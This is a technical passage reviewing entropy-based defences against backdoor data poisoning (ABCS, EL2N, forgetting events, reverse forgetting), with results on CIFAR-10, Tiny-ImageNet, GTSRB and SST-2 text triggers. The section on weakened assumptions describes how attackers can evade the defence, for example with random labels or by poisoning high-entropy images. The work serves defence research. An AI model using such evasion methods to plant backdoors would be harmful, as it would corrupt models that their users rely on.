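The method assumes that a model is less uncertain about poisoned examples than about clean ones, which puts the poisoned examples at the bottom of the ranking. It also assumes that poisoned examples are rarer than clean ones, so most of the informative examples it selects come from the ordinary task. These assumptions can conflict, because a model learns a rare trigger more slowly and may stay uncertain about it for longer.

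### Entropy over three epochs

Prediction entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible labels. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all $C$ labels are equally likely. Cumulative entropy rescales this quantity at each epoch and averages it over $T$ epochs:

$$\mathrm{CENT}(x_i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{H_t(x_i)-H_t^{\min}}{H_t^{\max}-H_t^{\min}}, \qquad H_t(x_i) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p(c \mid x_i;\theta_t)\,\ln p(c \mid x_i;\theta_t).$$

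Here $H_t^{\min}$ and $H_t^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies in the dataset at epoch $t$. Without the rescaling, early epochs would dominate the average, because entropy falls as training proceeds.

The next table shows the calculation for two invented examples in a two-class problem. The lowest entropy in the dataset is 0 at every epoch, and the highest falls from 0.69 to 0.65 to 0.55 over the three epochs.

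| Example | Highest class probability, epochs 1 to 3 | Entropy | Rescaled entropy | Cumulative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently predicted | 0.90, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.325, 0.056, 0.056 | 0.47, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Uncertainly predicted | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.673, 0.611, 0.500 | 0.98, 0.94, 0.91 | 0.94 |

ABCS would keep the second example and probably drop the first.

Unlike loss and confidence, entropy does not depend on the assigned label. Suppose a picture of a cat carries a trigger and the label "dog", and the model has not yet learned the trigger. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and "dog" 0.05, the loss is high (3.0) but the entropy is low (0.20). Once the model has learned the trigger and reversed these probabilities, the entropy is again 0.20. Entropy is high only while the model is switching from "cat" to "dog". A slowly learned poison can therefore have low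 cumulative entropy, as long as the switch is quick.

### The three stages

ABCS starts with a 10-epoch warm-up on the whole poisoned dataset and uses it to set the size of the coreset. The defender averages the rescaled entropy of all examples whose assigned label the model predicts correctly, then counts the examples in the dataset whose cumulative entropy is above this average to get the size. Including wrongly predicted examples in the average would raise it and make the coreset smaller. On Tiny-ImageNet, this variant kept 49% of the data instead of 82%, and clean accuracy fell from 61.11% to 38.53%.

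The second stage lasts 40 epochs. In each epoch, the model trains on the whole dataset, then partly unlearns the examples with above-average entropy. The defender then measures every example's entropy and adds it to the running total. For the unlearning step, Zhao and Wressnegger replace the assigned label with a much softer target. With ten classes, the target gives the assigned label a probability of 0.19 and every other label 0.09. This target has an entropy of 2.27, close to the maximum of 2.30, so the step makes uncertain examples even more uncertain. A low learning rate and a penalty on large parameter changes keep the step from severely damaging the model.

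The unlearning widens the gap between poisoned and clean examples if the poisons already have low entropy. The same step would move a poison with above-average entropy further toward the coreset.

After the last selection epoch, the defender keeps the examples with the highest cumulative entropy, up to the number fixed in the warm-up, and trains a new model on only these examples for 200 epochs. The whole procedure took 0.97 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet.

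### Forgetting events as a selection criterion

Researchers who want to shrink clean datasets have long kept the most forgotten examples. If poisons are easy to learn and retain, the same rule should leave them out. Zhao and Wressnegger tested this on CIFAR-10 with a blended picture as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%. They selected coresets of various sizes by forgetting events and by two other scores that use the assigned label. GraNd measures the size of the gradient that an example produces. EL2N measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the assigned label,

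$$\mathrm{EL2N}_t(x_i) = \lVert p(\cdot \mid x_i;\theta_t) - e_{y_i}\rVert_2,$$

where $e_{y_i}$ puts all the probability on the assigned label. Zhao and Wressnegger accumulated this error over the epochs.

All three criteria gave good clean accuracy, but only EL2N kept the attack's success rate low, at 2% to 6%. Selecting often-forgotten images did not exclude enough poison. The paper shows the results for forgetting events and GraNd only in charts.

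Forgetting counts from a similar experiment by Xia and colleagues suggest a reason. The network forgot roughly a third of the poisoned images at least once, and these contributed most to the backdoor. A coreset of often-forgotten images therefore keeps the stronger poisons and leaves out the weaker ones.

EL2N failed against WaNet, the image-warping attack, probably because models learn its trigger slowly. Before the model learns the trigger, the cat labeled "dog" in the example has an EL2N score of 1.34, close to the maximum of 1.41, so an error-based ranking would place the picture among the most informative in the dataset. Cumulative entropy without the warm-up and unlearning did better against WaNet. It greatly reduced the attack success rate when the coreset contained 40% of the data, though the rate was still fairly high at 50%.

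Adding up each image's scores over epochs matters as much as the choice of score. When Zhao and Wressnegger selected images by their entropy at a single epoch, the coreset occasionally contained few poisoned images but more often contained many, especially late in training, when the model's predictions had become confident on clean images too. Adding up the scores removed most of this variation for entropy and for the margin between the two highest probabilities, but not for a score based on the highest probability alone.

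### Poisons remaining and accuracy

The table shows the full method's results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, averaged over five runs. The poisoning rate was 5%, or 2,500 images. The number of poisons kept is calculated from the coreset's size and the share of it that was poisoned. Without a defense, every attack succeeded at least 95% of the time.

| Attack | Share of data kept | Poisons kept | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, no defense |
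|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 54.5% | 0 | 1.00% | 94.38% | 94.53% |
| Blended picture | 53.9% | 0 | 0.77% | 94.62% | 94.49% |
| Patch with perturbed content (clean-label) | 54.5% | 0 | 0.88% | 94.51% | 94.46% |
| Input-dependent trigger (IAB) | 54.9% | about 3 | 1.22% | 94.30% | 94.53% |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 57.8% | about 58 | 0.89% | 94.13% | 94.02% |
| Different trigger for each image (ISSBA) | 54.0% | 0 | 1.22% | 94.66% | 94.51% |
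| Low-frequency pattern | 54.9% | about 52 | 3.04% | 94.06% | 94.70% |
| Adaptive blend | 56.0% | about 151 | 5.71% | 94.37% | 94.02% |

The adaptive blend attack, which hides random pieces of the trigger in each training image, was the hardest case, but ABCS still excluded about 94% of the poisons. HARVEY left this attack with a success rate of 75.42%. The average success rate over the eight attacks was 1.84% with ABCS, 15.32% with HARVEY and 25.58% with Anti-Backdoor Learning, which used a fixed loss threshold for all attacks.

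As a detector, ABCS would be very imprecise. Against the blended-picture attack, it discarded all 2,500 poisons but also about 20,600 clean images, for a precision of 11%. Losing those clean images hardly affected accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell much more when BaDLoss deleted a similar share of the data, probably because BaDLoss tends to delete difficult images and ABCS easy ones, although the networks and training settings also differed.

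The size of the coreset varies with the dataset. Against the blended trigger, ABCS kept 33% of GTSRB but 82% of Tiny-ImageNet. On GTSRB, the attack success rate averaged about 1.4% over eight attacks, and clean accuracy was almost unchanged. On the two traffic signs that were hardest to classify, the retrained model did at least as well as one trained on all the clean data. On Tiny-ImageNet, attack success rates for the patch, WaNet and four other attacks were at most 0.51%, though clean accuracy fell from 61.29% to 58.01% with ISSBA.

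When the training data contain no poison, ABCS lowers accuracy less than most of its rivals do. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.77% with ABCS and 94.64% with ordinary training, and on Tiny-ImageNet it was 61.19% with ABCS and 62.22% with ordinary training.

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested ABCS on text. On SST-2, with SEEP's published attack settings, ABCS reduced the success rate of a rare-word trigger to 4.9%, compared with 7.4% for SEEP. SEEP did slightly better against paraphrases with an unusual sentence structure, reducing the success rate to 10.0%, compared with 12.7% for ABCS.

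### Where the assumptions weaken

A poison with high entropy ends up in the coreset, where it makes up a larger share of the data than it did in the full dataset. If ABCS kept 54% of a dataset and all of its poisons, the poisoning rate would nearly double, and the final model would train on that coreset for 200 epochs.

Zhao and Wressnegger tried several ways to raise the entropy of poisoned images:

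- An attacker who poisons the 5% of clean images with the highest cumulative entropy starts from pictures that are already hard to classify. After ABCS, the attack success rate was 6.44% for WaNet, 8.20% for the low-frequency pattern and 11.69% for the adaptive blend, all higher than with random images.
- An attacker can first reduce CIFAR-10 to its most informative half and then poison that, which leaves fewer easy clean images to discard. With WaNet, 1.38% of the selected data was still poisoned, and the attack succeeded 4.40% of the time. Clean accuracy fell from 93.92% to 92.02%.
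- An attacker can give some of the triggered images random labels instead of the target label, so that the trigger no longer predicts one class reliably.

Random labels weakened ABCS the most. When half of the poisoned images had them, the average entropy of the poisons was often higher than that of clean images during the first 30 epochs, the reverse of the first assumption. After ABCS, the success rate was still 30.03% for IAB and 23.99% for the low-frequency pattern. The same change also weakened the attack itself, lowering IAB's success rate without a defense from nearly 100% to 71.25%. But a backdoor that works 30% of the time may be enough for many purposes. With random labels on only 10% of the poisons, the success rate after ABCS was below 6% for five of the seven attacks and reached 13.94% for the adaptive blend.

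The lowest poisoning rate tested was 1%. At that rate, the gap between poisoned and clean losses was smaller in the first epochs, and a few poisoned examples were more likely to enter the coreset, but attack success stayed below 5%. These results give little evidence about rates such as 0.3%, where low-loss isolation failed in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, or about Narcissus, which uses 25 poisoned images.

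In another test, all the poisoned images came from one class, also at a rate of 1%, and the attack's average success rate was again below 5%. Unlike the partial backdoor in Telltale's tests, this attack apparently included no correctly labeled images from other classes with the same trigger. Adding such images might well raise the entropy of the poisoned ones.

Evidence on clean-label poisons comes from one attack, the patch with perturbed content. ABCS excluded all of these images at a poisoning rate of 5%, the same rate at which low-loss isolation failed in *BackdoorBench*. ABCS may have succeeded because it switches off data augmentation during selection, which keeps the patch intact. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) also reports low entropy for clean-label poisons in a model trained on the suspicious data.

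Other clean-label attacks could behave differently. A model can classify an image with faint stripes from its content, so the image's entropy may depend mainly on how hard it is to classify. If striped images had the same range of entropies as clean ones, ABCS would keep about 54% of them and the poisoning rate would not change. Narcissus could be even harder to filter out because it poisons so few images. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test either attack.

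The selection would probably keep examples with flipped labels too, since the model may be uncertain about them for many epochs. Telltale and BaDLoss tend to delete such examples, while ABCS could increase their share of the data it keeps.

### Reverse forgetting

*Backdoor poisoned sample detection via reverse forgetting* (Yan and You, 2026) also uses entropy, but it causes forgetting instead of recording it. The method requires a model trained on the poisoned dataset, plus a separate trusted clean set equal to 2% to 5% of the data. It trains the model for five epochs to make its predictions on the trusted images as uncertain as possible, then adds the 10% to 20% of suspicious images with the highest entropy to the trusted set. For another 50 epochs, the model unlearns this enlarged set while it continues to learn the remaining images normally. Clean images end up with high entropy and poisoned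 ones with low entropy, and a threshold separates them. On CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, the average detection rate over four attacks was 99.28% and the false positive rate 0.06%, which gives a precision of about 99%. The method found 99.83% of the poisoned images in one of the four, the clean-label stripe attack. However, Yan and You report no test on a dataset without poison, where their clustering step would still divide the images into two groups and flag some of them. The method also doesn't count forgetting events, so its success is not evidence that natural forgetting during training reveals poison.
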